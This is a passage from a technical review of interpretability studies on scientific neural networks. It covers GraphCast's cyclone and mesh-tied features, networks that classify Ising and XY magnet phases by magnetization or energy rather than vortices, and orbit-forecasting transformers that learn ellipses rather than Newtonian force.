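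Removing the excess reduced the storms' deepening by a median of 2.5 hPa for convection and 3.0 hPa for vorticity (normal pressure at sea level is about 1,013 hPa). The same edit to control features, which are active about as often worldwide, changed the deepening by less than 0.1 hPa. This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because inside the storms the controls were only about 2% as active as the convection features, so the edit removed almost nothing.

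Amplifying the convection feature by the best factor for each storm cut the error in forecast central pressure by 2% to 75%, with a median of 51%. Amplifying the vorticity feature in the same way cut it by 15% to 71%, with a median of 42%.

However, Gu and Last found the best factor by trying six values of α, from 1 to 3, and comparing each result with what happened according to ERA5. One of the six values leaves the forecast unchanged, so the best value can never increase a storm's error, and even a feature with haphazard effects would seem to help. A forecaster would have to choose the factor before knowing how the storm develops. To imitate this, Gu and Last also gave each storm the factor that had worked best on the other six storms. They compared the results with a standard bias correction, which adds the average error on the other six storms to the predicted pressure without changing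 the model.

| Storm | Unmodified forecast | Convection, best factor | Convection, factor from other storms | Vorticity, factor from other storms | Bias correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 8.87 | 2.59 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 3.96 |
| Michael | 6.40 | 1.62 | 5.72 | 2.50 | 1.78 |
| Haishen | 4.87 | 2.37 | 12.88 | 3.90 | 2.70 |
| Goni | 4.71 | 1.98 | 3.73 | 2.40 | 1.05 |
| Haiyan | 1.81 | 1.23 | 7.54 | 1.47 | 1.98 |
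| Patricia | 6.56 | 6.44 | 6.50 | 3.81 | 2.28 |
| Wilma | 11.37 | 8.94 | 9.69 | 6.74 | 7.25 |
| Median | 6.40 | 2.37 | 7.43 | 2.54 | 2.28 |

(Errors in hPa.)

When the amplification factor was chosen without hindsight, amplifying convection made the forecasts of Haishen and Haiyan much worse and gave a higher median error than the unmodified forecast. Amplifying vorticity kept nearly all of its advantage, because a factor of 3 was the best or close to the best for every storm. The bias correction still had a slightly lower median error than amplifying either feature.

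The errors are also measured against ERA5, whose grid is too coarse to capture the centre of an intense cyclone. For these seven storms, ERA5's lowest pressures are more than 40 hPa higher than the best measurements, so a forecast can agree closely with ERA5 and still greatly underestimate the real storm's intensity.

These problems mostly affect how useful the features are for correcting forecasts. The evidence that GraphCast uses the features is stronger, since reducing them weakened storms and amplifying them deepened storms. Gu and Last also doubled the excess in a group of three convection features for five Southern Hemisphere storms, without tuning for each storm. The error fell by 5% to 70% in four storms and rose by 9% in the fifth.

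Gu and Last's experiment does not show whether GraphCast builds its cyclone variable out of convection and vorticity. When they doubled either the convection features or the vorticity features during Hurricane Ida, MacMillan and Ouellette's cyclone feature became up to 65% more active over two days. But all of these features are in layer 8, so none can affect another within a single step. The edit must have produced a stronger storm in the forecast, which the model then received as its next input. The cyclone feature would respond to that storm however GraphCast computes it.

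### Features tied to the mesh

MacMillan and Ouellette had also found features that seemed to follow the mesh instead of the weather. Gu and Last tested this by rotating the whole atmosphere around the globe (by 90 degrees, for example) while leaving the mesh in place. A cyclone feature should move with its storm. Six features stayed on the same nodes in all five rotations.

They then removed one of the six features from two-day forecasts and measured the error in the height at which pressure falls to 500 hPa, a standard summary of large-scale weather. The error rose by 1.50 metres, or 19%. It barely changed when they removed a feature that marks land and covers a similar area, or when they removed the vorticity feature, even though that feature strongly affects individual storms. Removing several of the other features tied to the mesh, especially those that cover less of it, had less effect.

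These features may exist because some nodes have long-range links. The model may have to treat those nodes differently, or it may use them to carry information between regions. Gu and Last did a preliminary test of the second idea by removing one such feature while amplifying vorticity, and the removal hardly changed the effect of the amplification. A more mundane explanation is that later layers rely on the feature as a constant, so removing it puts the network in a state that no real input produces. The land feature is some evidence against this, because its pattern is also fixed and the model still worked without it.

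Whether a feature helps prediction is therefore a different question from whether people can recognise it as a concept. The vorticity feature is easy to recognise but barely affects the global score, while the mesh feature improves the score but has no meaning outside GraphCast. The argument from prediction is only about which features are useful, so it also applies to variables that exist only because of how engineers laid out the nodes.

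### How the search favours familiar concepts

Researchers usually identify a feature by matching it to a weather concept they already know. MacMillan and Ouellette's labelled dataset covered cyclones, atmospheric rivers and blocking, in which a weather system stalls for days. Gu and Last matched features to standard weather variables, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their three attributes in advance. With the software described in *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models* (Tempest, Beylich and Craig, 2026), the user starts from a region that contains a known weather pattern, although Tempest and colleagues note that a model may use concepts people have not yet discovered.

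A search of this kind can show that a familiar concept is present, but not how much of the model's activity consists of familiar concepts. Most of the features in Liu and colleagues' main autoencoder had an F1 below 0.1 for cyclone position, and determining what else those features do was outside the study's scope.

Kasteleyn and Lucic (2026), in *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?*, studied the overall pattern of activations in a small version of Aurora, a weather model from Microsoft, and found that stormy days did not form a separate cluster. The direction along which the activations varied most separated winter from summer and accounted for 24% of the variation. The study included only 17 stormy days and averaged the activations over the whole United States, which would dilute the effect of any single storm, so the result doesn't rule out a cyclone feature.

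The features a search finds also depend on the tool. MacMillan and Ouellette found no good feature for blocking in GraphCast, with a best F1 of 0.1. In *Beyond Linear Superposition*, Cheon (2026) examined a smaller model, SONNY, with a modified autoencoder in which each feature learns its own response curve. Cheon found a feature centred on western Europe that was most active during the heatwave of June 2019, which a blocking system had caused. Adding more of this feature raised the forecast temperature by up to 1.4°C on average across Europe. The closest match from an ordinary autoencoder was 51 degrees away, over the Middle East, although both autoencoders had a feature within 3 degrees of Typhoon Mangkhut. This makes the failure to find a blocking feature in GraphCast weak evidence that there is none, though it doesn't prove that GraphCast represents blocking, because the two models differ.

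Hu, Higuera-Mendieta and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry*, worked in the opposite order. They trained autoencoders on a version of Aurora that forecasts air pollution, ranked the features by how much of the activity each could account for at its peak, and removed the top ten one at a time before trying to interpret the effects. Removing the highest-ranked feature changed the forecast for ozone near the ground by 0.84 parts per billion on average and by as much as 24 in some places. They didn't measure whether the forecast got worse, so the feature influences the forecast but may not improve it. Removing either of the two features they describe in detail changed the forecasts for all the pollutants at once, in patterns that matched no single atmospheric process.

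## Magnetic phases: magnetization learned instead of vortices

Physicists often model a magnet as a grid of small arrows, called spins. The Ising and XY models are two of the simplest models of this type, and they look alike. A network trained on the Ising model learned the variable that physicists use to define its phases, but networks trained on the XY model identified the phase accurately without learning the vortices that physicists use to explain it.

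### The Ising model and magnetization

In the Ising model, each spin points up or down, and neighbouring spins have a lower energy when they agree. When the grid is cold, most spins point the same way, and when it is hot, their directions are nearly random. On a square grid, the boundary between these two phases lies at a temperature of about 2.27, in units that set the strength of the interaction between neighbours to 1. The magnetization is the average spin,

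m = (1/N) Σ σᵢ,

where σᵢ is +1 for up and −1 for down, and N is the number of spins. It is far from zero in the cold phase and close to zero in the hot phase.

Carrasquilla and Melko (2016), in *Machine learning phases of matter*, trained a network with 100 hidden units to identify the phase from the raw spins. It was right for 94% of new grids 10 spins wide, and for up to 99% of those 40 spins wide. To explain how the network did this, they designed one by hand with only three hidden units. The first unit is active when the magnetization, m, is clearly positive, the second when m is clearly negative, and the third unless m is clearly negative. This network also identified the phase very accurately. They then trained a three-unit network from random weights, and the input to each hidden unit became close to a linear function of m.

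The larger network also located the transition on a triangular grid, which it had never seen, at 3.636, compared with the exact value of 3.641. This makes sense if it used the magnetization, since m doesn't depend on which spins are neighbours. Magnetization is also easy to learn gradually, because the sum of even a few spins gives some information about the phase, and adding more spins makes it more reliable.

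Magnetization alone is not always enough to identify a cold grid. A cold grid sometimes splits into two regions with opposite spins, so that m is close to zero, and *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025) notes that a network can misclassify cold grids with low magnetization unless it also uses their energy. In *Parameter diagnostics of phases and phase transition learning by neural networks*, Suchsland and Wessel (2018) added many split grids to the training data. Their convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole grid. With the added data, some filters averaged nearby spins, while others detected the borders between regions. The network added up those borders to estimate the energy and combined this estimate with the magnetization.

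Carrasquilla and Melko's paper also gives an early example of a shortcut variable. They trained a convolutional network on a model whose cold phase has no magnetization. In the model's lowest-energy state, the spins on the four sides of every square multiply to +1, and spins of one kind form closed loops across the grid. The network recognised this state with 100% accuracy. Physicists characterise the phase by the loops, but tests on altered grids showed that the network relied only on the products of the spins around each square.

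### The XY model and its vortices

In the XY model, each spin can point in any direction in the plane, so an angle θ describes it. The energy is

E = −Σ cos(θᵢ − θⱼ),

where the sum covers all pairs of neighbours. It is lowest when all the arrows are parallel.

If you go counterclockwise around a point called a vortex, the arrows also turn counterclockwise by 360 degrees. If you go around an antivortex in the same direction, they turn 360 degrees clockwise. At low temperatures, vortices appear only in close pairs with antivortices, and their turns cancel out far from the pair. At the Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, at a temperature of about 0.893, the pairs begin to separate. In an infinite grid, the arrows have no average direction at any temperature above zero, so magnetization can't distinguish the phases.

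In a finite grid, however, the arrows do have an average direction. At the transition, the magnetization shrinks only as L^(−1/8), where L is the width of the grid. Increasing the width from 8 to 64 reduces it by just 23%, and halving it would take a grid 256 times as wide. Every grid that researchers can put into a network therefore has a magnetization the network could learn, though physicists regard it as an artefact of the grid's finite size.

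### What the convolutional network learned instead

In *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017) asked whether a network would learn vortices given only raw angles and phase labels. They used lattice widths from 8 to 64 for two standard networks, and up to 72 for a network of their own design. For each width, they simulated 1,000 training configurations at each of 64 temperatures between 0.1 and 3.0, and labelled each one by whether its temperature was below or above the transition.

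One of the standard networks had a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, and its accuracy was poor on grids wider than 48. The other was a convolutional network, which became more accurate as the grids grew. To find out what it was using, Beach and colleagues looked at the temperature where it gave both phases a probability of 50%. According to theory, the apparent transition temperature in a finite grid is

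T(L) ≈ 0.893 + π² / (4c (log L)²),

where c is a constant, so small grids should give a value that is too high. When they trained the convolutional network on vortices that they had calculated in advance, its 50% point roughly followed this curve. When they trained it on raw angles, there was no clear trend. They suggested that the network had learned a separate magnetization threshold for each width, placed wherever it best matched the labels.

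They then trained the convolutional network on deliberately wrong labels. They chose a false transition temperature T*, labelled every configuration as below or above it, trained a new network, and repeated this for many values of T*. A network that relies on the real difference between the phases should do best when T* is close to the real transition temperature, 0.893, or near either end of the range, where nearly all configurations have the same label. With raw angles as input and grids of width 64, the accuracy was above 98.5% for every false boundary below the real one. The networks must therefore have used something that changes steadily as a cold grid warms up. Magnetization does this, whereas the vortices in cold grids are always few and closely paired.

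This is good evidence that the networks did not rely on vortices, but weaker evidence for magnetization, because energy also changes steadily in a cold grid. Suchsland and Wessel repeated the experiment with a simpler convolutional network and inspected its 12 filters. About half of them measured differences between neighbouring angles. Most of the others corrected for the jump at 360 degrees, which makes arrows at 359 and 1 degrees look far apart. One unit in the next layer received a total signal from the filters that was almost a linear function of the energy. The accuracy on wrong labels also followed the pattern for an energy threshold more closely than that for a magnetization threshold.

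Suchsland and Wessel found that their network added up the differences between spin orientations over the whole grid, which estimates the energy but loses track of where the spins turn full circle. *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025) takes such differences as a sign that a network tends to learn vortex structure, but computing them is only the first step in finding a vortex.

### A network that could compute vortices

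A standard network might fail to learn vortices because its design makes them hard to compute. Beach and colleagues therefore built a network whose first three layers could calculate them exactly:

1. Four filters, each covering a square of four spins, calculate the differences between neighbouring angles along the sides of the square.
2. A fixed function brings each difference into the range from −180 to 180 degrees by adding or subtracting 360 where necessary.
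3. A final filter adds up the four differences.

Suppose the arrows at the corners of a square, taken counterclockwise, point at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. The differences are 90, 90, 90 and −270. They sum to zero, as they would for any four angles, because each angle is added once and subtracted once. The second step turns −270 into 90, so the sum becomes 360, which indicates a vortex. The sum is −360 for an antivortex and 0 for most squares.

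The researchers hard-coded the second step into the network, so training only had to find the filters. The filters have just 20 weights, apart from constants that should be zero. The remaining layers use the result to classify the phase.

They trained three versions. The first kept the filters fixed at the vortex solution, the second started them there but allowed them to change during training, and the third started them at random values.

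On grids less than 16 spins wide, the fixed version had a much higher loss than the other two. The version that started at the vortex solution moved away from it, and its third layer no longer output whole numbers of turns. A small grid contains few vortices, and the fixed network discards everything else about the spins, including their average direction.

The ranking by loss changed near a width of 32, or about 1,000 spins, and the fixed version had the lowest loss on wider grids. On these wider grids, the second version kept the vortex solution throughout training, so the solution is a stable local minimum. The random version never reached it at any width, and the values in its third layer did not resemble whole turns.

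The small grids confirm that training does not preserve an intermediate variable that makes predictions worse, even when the network starts with it. On large grids, the network could represent the vortex solution, which gave better predictions than the random version reached. Training would have kept this solution but did not reach it from random weights. Researchers who tested only the random version would have found no vortices at any width and could not have told these two situations apart.

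Beach and colleagues suggest that the loss landscape is so rough that gradient descent might take exponentially long to find the vortex solution. The filters themselves suggest a reason. If three of the four differences have the correct weight and the fourth has a weight of zero, the sum is no longer a whole number of turns. It is off by the missing difference, which varies from square to square, so a nearly complete detector gives a blurred signal. Meanwhile, almost any filter that compares neighbouring angles says something about the energy, so training has an easier way to lower the loss. (With parity, a half-built detector gives no advantage at all.)

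The researchers also tried to get the network to learn vortices by penalising third-layer values that were not whole numbers. The values then clustered around zero, so the layer avoided the penalty without detecting anything.

Beach and colleagues give another possible explanation for the fixed version's advantage on large grids, which is that it had fewer weights to train. They could not determine whether the vortex solution is the best one available to the full network or only the best that any version reached in the time they allowed.

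### The best possible prediction doesn't need vortices

Later theory suggests that vortices are never necessary for this task. A configuration x in equilibrium at temperature T has the probability

P(x | T) = e^(−E(x)/T) / Z(T),

where Z(T) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the training data has equally many configurations at each temperature, the probability that x belongs to the cold phase is

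P(cold | x) = Σ_(T < 0.893) P(x | T) / Σ_(all T) P(x | T).

The configuration enters this formula only through its energy, so energy is a sufficient statistic for temperature. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2023) make this argument for a broad class of systems in equilibrium in *Mapping out phase diagrams with generative classifiers*. Two XY configurations with the same energy should get the same prediction even if one has vortices and the other has none. Since a lower energy always makes a lower temperature more likely, the ideal predictor just compares the energy with a threshold.

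This is consistent with Suchsland and Wessel's results on the XY model, where a simple energy threshold was more accurate than their trained network. In the Ising model, the network did better than an energy threshold when the data included split grids. That exception is also consistent, because the formula doesn't apply to those grids, which had not reached equilibrium.

On large grids, vortices helped a network of a particular design that trained on a limited number of examples. The theory implies that a network that computed the energy precisely would not have needed them. In *Replacing neural networks by optimal analytical predictors*, Arnold and Schäfer (2022) had already derived the best possible output for several such methods, including the one with deliberately wrong labels, and included the XY model in their tests.

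Physicists care about vortices because they explain why there is a transition at a temperature of 0.893. The network's task didn't require that explanation, because the researchers had already labeled each configuration as above or below that temperature. To predict the labels, the network only needed a quantity that tracks temperature closely.

### Removing the boundary from the labels

More recent experiments have avoided giving the network the answer. Fan, Li and Xue (2026), in *Machine-learning extraction of size-dependent temperature scales in the 2D XY model*, trained a standard image-recognition network on the raw angles of spins in grids between 16 and 256 spins wide. The training configurations were all either very cold, with temperatures below 0.1, or very hot, with temperatures between 3.9 and 4.0. They tested the network on temperatures in between and recorded the temperature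 at which it gave each phase a probability of 50%. This temperature fell as the grids grew, consistent with the theoretical curve.

Fan and colleagues found that their network's 50% point stayed close to the temperature at which the total magnetization fluctuates most. Both temperatures fall as the grid grows, which casts doubt on Beach and colleagues' earlier proposal that such a trend might show whether a network uses vortices. Fan and colleagues did not examine their network's internal activity, so it could have used magnetization, energy or something else.

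Mochizuki and Miyajima conclude in their review, *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transitions* (2025), that most successful methods still need either prior knowledge of the transition or preprocessed input. For example, the network in *BKT transitions of the XY and six-state clock models* (2025) receives correlations between distant spins instead of the spins themselves. (Berezinskii's name is often added to those of Kosterlitz and Thouless, which gives the abbreviation BKT.)

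Mochizuki and Miyajima's alternative is to train a network to identify the temperature of a configuration from among 200 to 300 possible values, and then look for a change in the pattern of its final weights. They tried this on a version of the XY model in which arrows can point in only eight directions. According to simulations, this model has transitions at temperatures of about 0.426 and 0.894. With raw arrow directions as input, the method gave 0.410 and 0.921.

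It was less successful on a model in which the arrows can also tilt out of the plane, even though the researchers gave the network the vortices as input. The weights changed at three temperatures, although there is only one transition. The lowest was roughly where vortices first appear, and the highest was where their number grows fastest. Only the middle one seemed related to the transition.

Suchsland and Wessel had a similar problem with vortex input in the XY model. Their network learned the density of vortices, which changes fastest at a temperature somewhat above the transition. The transition is defined by whether the vortices are paired, so a network that finds every vortex still lacks the defining variable. To detect pairing from the spin angles, it would have to locate the vortices and then determine how they are arranged.

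### Predicting whole configurations

A network trained to reproduce every arrow also has to get the vortices right. In *Learning thermodynamics and topological order of the 2D XY model*, Zhang (2024) trained restricted Boltzmann machines, networks with a single hidden layer that learn how probable each whole configuration is. Each of 16 temperatures had its own machine, trained on 20,000 configurations. The machines generated configurations with nearly the right number of vortex pairs, though slightly too many at temperatures below about 1.1 and too few above it.

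Zhang also looked for signs of the transition in the weights and found that spins four or five places apart had unusually similar weights near the transition temperature. Zhang suspects that this reflects the separation of vortex pairs, but didn't show that any hidden unit represents a vortex. The vortices are also directly readable from the generated arrows, so they don't meet Li and colleagues' condition that an emergent variable must not be readable from the output.

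A model can even generate vortices correctly without representing them. Jha (2026), in *Capturing the Topological Phase Transition and Thermodynamics of the 2D XY Model*, trained a network on grids 64 spins wide to predict how turning each arrow slightly would change the probability of the whole configuration. For a configuration without added noise, the correct answer is

∂ log P / ∂θᵢ = (1/T) Σ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ),

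where the sum covers the four neighbours of spin i. By repeatedly adjusting random arrows according to these predictions, the model produced configurations with an accurate heat capacity and the expected transition, and it also worked for grid widths it had not been trained on. The formula uses only five angles at a time and doesn't mention vortices. They can arise from many local adjustments, just as they do in the simulations that produced the training data. During training the network also sees noisy configurations, for which the correct answer is more complicated, so it may have learned more than this formula.

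Some methods find vortices in raw angles without learning to predict an outcome. *Machine learning applications in cold atom quantum simulators* (2025) describes how diffusion maps group configurations that can be continuously deformed into each other. Vortices obstruct such deformations, so the method separated configurations with vortices from those without. Unlike phase labels, its measure of similarity made vortices relevant from the start.

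Interpretable networks show that models can also learn a simpler variable in problems that don't involve vortices. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) presents a network that must base its predictions on a few averages over small groups of spins, so researchers can write its decision as a formula. On measurements from a quantum version of the Ising model, the network used magnetization. It therefore detected the point where the spins stop pointing the same way, rather than the later point where neighbouring spins begin to alternate, which defines the ordered phase.

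*Topological defects in out-of-equilibrium systems* (2026) points out that the networks used so far to study vortices are fully connected or convolutional, and suggests trying attention. Once a grid of 10,000 or more spins has had time to settle, about 100 numbers can describe the positions, directions of rotation and shapes of the remaining vortices, and these numbers seem to contain most of the information about the spins. The thesis proposes training a network to rebuild the whole grid from those numbers, which would test whether they are enough.

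## Planetary orbits: does a model that forecasts them learn forces?

Vortices explain the transition in the XY model, but a network can identify the phase without them. Planetary orbits raise a similar problem. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse with the Sun at one focus, and that the line from the Sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Later that century, Isaac Newton explained these patterns with a force between the Sun and each planet,

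F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

Kepler's description is enough to forecast an orbit. Let a be half the ellipse's longest diameter, e its eccentricity (0 for a circle and close to 1 for a long, thin ellipse) and T the time the planet takes to go round once. To find the planet's position at a time t after its closest approach to the Sun, one solves Kepler's equation,

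2πt/T = E − e sin E,

for the angle E. With the Sun at the origin, the planet is then at

x = a(cos E − e), y = a√(1 − e²) sin E.

These formulas contain no force. Newton's method works from moment to moment. If **r** is the planet's position, M is the Sun's mass and Δt is a short time step, then

**r**_next ≈ 2**r**_now − **r**_before − Δt² GM **r**_now / |**r**_now|³.

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last is the effect of gravity. Suppose GM is 1, the time step is 0.2, and the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) on a circle of radius 1. A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Gravity shifts this by 0.04 towards the Sun, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

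If only its star's gravity acts on a planet, both methods give the same orbit, so accurate forecasts don't show which one a model uses. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes another method that doesn't use force.

The paper's baseline procedure draws a smooth curve through a planet's recorded angles in the sky. Newton's law also applies where Kepler's ellipses fail, such as when three bodies all pull strongly on each other.

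### A transformer that forecasts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer trained to forecast orbits had gone beyond describing how planets move, as Kepler did, to learning the force that explains their motion, as Newton did. Each simulated system had one star, 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's mass, and one to ten planets. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other because planets are much lighter than stars.

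The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position from a list of up to 1,000 earlier positions, recorded at intervals of a week or six months. The list did not include velocities or masses. They divided each coordinate, which ranged from −50 to 50 times the distance between the Earth and the Sun, into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token. The training data covered 10 million systems, or 20 billion tokens.

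On new systems, the forecasts had an R² above 0.9999. One step ahead, their squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than for a forecast that the planet would not move. At 100 steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

The expected variable was force, or more generally the Newtonian state: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. But Vafa and colleagues generated the orbits by solving Kepler's equation, so the best possible forecast of this data doesn't need force as an intermediate step, although it does need some equivalent of the orbit's shape and the planet's place on it.

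### The inductive bias probe

A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to generalize in one way rather than another when its training examples allow both. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model that has learned Newtonian mechanics should rely on the Newtonian state when it learns a new task from a few examples. Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures this bias from the model's predictions, without using its internal activity.

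The test is simplest when there are separate states, such as Othello boards. Let φ(x) be the state that input x leads to. The researchers give every state a random label, 0 or 1, and fine-tune the model on 100 labelled inputs, which means training it further with all its weights free to change. They then record its predictions m(x) for other inputs, and repeat the process with 100 different sets of labels. Two scores summarise the results:

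R-IB = P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − P[m(x) = m(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

R-IB is the share of same-state pairs that get the same prediction, and D-IB is the share of different-state pairs that get different predictions. Suppose that move lists a and b lead to one board, and c and d lead to another. A model might make these predictions after fine-tuning on each of the four possible labellings:

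| Labels of the two boards | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The predictions for a and b, or for c and d, agree in 6 of 8 cases, so R-IB is 0.75. For the four pairs with different boards, the predictions differ in 8 of 16 cases, so D-IB is 0.5. A perfect learner would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of only 0.5, since the two boards have the same label half the time. A model that always predicted 1 would also have an R-IB of 1, but its D-IB would be 0. Vafa and colleagues rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

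Orbital states vary continuously, so two inputs almost never share one exactly. For orbits, the researchers used labels that were linear functions of the state and measured how similar the predictions for two inputs were across the fine-tuned models:

I(x, x′) = −average of (m(x) − m(x′))².

They compared this with the same measure for an oracle, a simple model that received the true state. The transformer often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

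The comparison with the oracle is somewhat unfair, because a light planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so the transformer could not have inferred that mass from positions. But Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both visibly move. It still did poorly after they fine-tuned it on two labelled points from every test orbit, which should have helped it with quantities that stay constant, such as mass.

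### Force predictions and nonsensical laws

To test force directly, the researchers also fine-tuned the original transformer to predict the forces on the eight planets of our solar system, giving it the true force vector at 1% of the points. Its predictions at the remaining points were poor. An oracle that averaged the forces from the two most similar labelled states did well, so the labels contained enough information for a learner that had the right state.

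Next, they fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the force in about 10,000 varied systems. They then used symbolic regression to search for a short formula that fit the transformer's predictions. In one sample of test points, the best formula was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and in another it was F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Symbolic regression didn't recover Newton's law in any of the five samples, but it did in all five when applied to the oracle's predictions.

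Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas are weak evidence for this. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and the five samples were random draws from the same test set. If no short formula fits the predictions, the search can easily return a different formula for each sample. The result does show that the predictions don't follow Newton's law.

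The researchers also gave three language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, an orbit of 450 points with the force at ten of them, without saying the numbers were forces. Most of their estimates for the remaining points were poor, but much stronger models have since replaced all three.

### States grouped by their legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the inductive bias probe to two kinds of data with discrete states. One was Othello, and the other was a line of up to five positions, which they call a lattice, where an agent moves left, moves right or stays put. They tested five designs: transformers, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM) and two newer networks that also carry a state from step to step (Mamba and Mamba-2). Nearly all the models' top predictions were legal moves. The table gives scores for models first trained to predict moves, with scores for untrained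 models of the same design in brackets.

| Design | Lattice, R-IB | Lattice, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.57 (0.35) | 0.80 (0.75) | 0.63 (0.23) | 0.80 (0.99) |
| LSTM | 0.78 (0.46) | 0.92 (0.72) | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.61 (0.68) |
| Transformer | 0.48 (0.27) | 0.68 (0.74) | 0.70 (0.71) | 0.62 (0.84) |
| Mamba | 0.57 (0.26) | 0.87 (0.77) | 0.68 (0.30) | 0.73 (0.93) |
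| Mamba-2 | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.86 (0.79) | 0.65 (0.47) | 0.69 (0.90) |

Learning to predict moves helped most models on the lattice. In Othello, it lowered every model's D-IB, so the models more often made the same prediction for different boards.

To find out which boards the models merged, the researchers compared pairs of boards that had the same legal moves with pairs that had different ones. The transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for the first kind of pair and 0.63 for the second, and every other model also had a lower D-IB for the first kind. When the researchers fine-tuned a Mamba model to output the whole board, its boards often had some wrong discs but exactly the right legal moves. This makes sense if training a model to predict the next move favours learning whatever determines that move.

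However, similarity between states might explain part of the gap. On the five-position lattice, the three middle positions have the same legal moves, and they are 1.3 steps apart on average, compared with 2.3 for other pairs of positions. Othello boards with the same legal moves probably also share more discs than other boards.

### Changing the design

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute the transformer's failure on orbits to its design. They made three changes to the design and tested them on simpler data, in which a single planet orbits a fixed star and GM always equals 1.

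The first change was to replace the bins with continuous coordinates. Each bin is initially represented by a random list of numbers, so before training, neighbouring bins are no more alike than distant ones. In Vafa and colleagues' trained transformer, a linear probe on these representations recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clouds. A model that represents distances this badly can hardly calculate 1/r².

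Liu and colleagues measured how much data it takes to learn the order of the bins in a simpler task, predicting points on a sine wave. With V bins and D training tokens, the error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15.

By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data for the same quality. Continuous coordinates don't require this extra data because the input already contains the spatial order.

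Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues trace this to errors that build up when a model uses its own forecasts as input. Their continuous model often sent the planet into the Sun or off to infinity. Their second change was therefore to add random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the correct next position as the target:

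loss = Σ ‖**r**_(i+1) − f(**r**_i + σ**ε**_i, …, **r**_0 + σ**ε**_0)‖².

Here f is the model's forecast, **ε** is random noise and σ sets the size of the noise. The model learns to forecast correctly from slightly wrong positions. With the best choice of σ, continuous coordinates outperform bins at every amount of training data.

With these two changes, the model predicted orbits well but seemed to rely on ellipses. With a context of 100 positions, linear probes recovered the lengths of the ellipse's axes and a vector for its orientation and eccentricity with an R² of about 0.998, but recovered the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

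The third change was to let the model see only the two latest positions. The R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and the R² for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The shift was gradual at intermediate context lengths.

A hundred noisy positions trace out much of an ellipse, and a model can average out their errors by fitting a curve to all of them. Two positions give the planet's location and approximate velocity, which is all that Newton's step-by-step method needs when GM is fixed. In principle the two positions also determine the ellipse, but calculating its shape from two nearby points is an indirect way to predict the third, so the force is more convenient to use when the context is short.

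Models with shorter contexts also made worse forecasts, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being robust to noise. In the step-by-step formula, an error in the earlier position shifts the forecast by the same amount, and an error in the current position shifts it by about twice as much. Training for accurate prediction thus favoured the ellipse, and the force became prominent only when the researchers withheld data that would have improved the forecast. A context of two positions would not be enough for Vafa and colleagues' systems, where the star's mass varies and the model has to infer it from earlier motion.

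The probe result for the short context is also less striking than it looks. Rearranging Newton's formula gives

acceleration ≈ (**r**_next − 2**r**_now + **r**_before) / Δt²,

which is a weighted sum of the two inputs and the output. Any accurate model that keeps its inputs available next to its forecast will contain the force in a nearly linear form, whether or not it calculated the force first. The force is then partly readable from the output, which Li and colleagues' conditions for an emergent variable rule out. Liu and colleagues used only probes, so they did not test whether editing the force changes the forecast.

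### Reading the force without fine-tuning

In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that the test is at fault rather than the model, because fine-tuning all the weights can destroy the structure researchers are looking for. They repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size, froze its weights and trained a linear probe on the activations of its tenth layer. The table compares this method with others on 50 sets of orbits outside the training range.

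| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen model | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Nonlinear probe on the frozen model | 0.88 | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 0.05 | 81.5% |

They then compared the network before and after fine-tuning. The early layers hardly changed, but activity in the deeper layers changed a lot. Among the units whose weights changed most, the best correlation with mass stayed the same, while the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star fell by about 0.15, even though the network needs the distance to calculate an inverse-square force.

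Internò and colleagues suggest that the narrow fine-tuning data caused this. All the stars in that data had the same mass, so the network could fit the labels with shortcuts that fail elsewhere. For Jupiter, the fine-tuned model's predictions had a correlation of about −0.9 with the true force, so they pointed in roughly the opposite direction.

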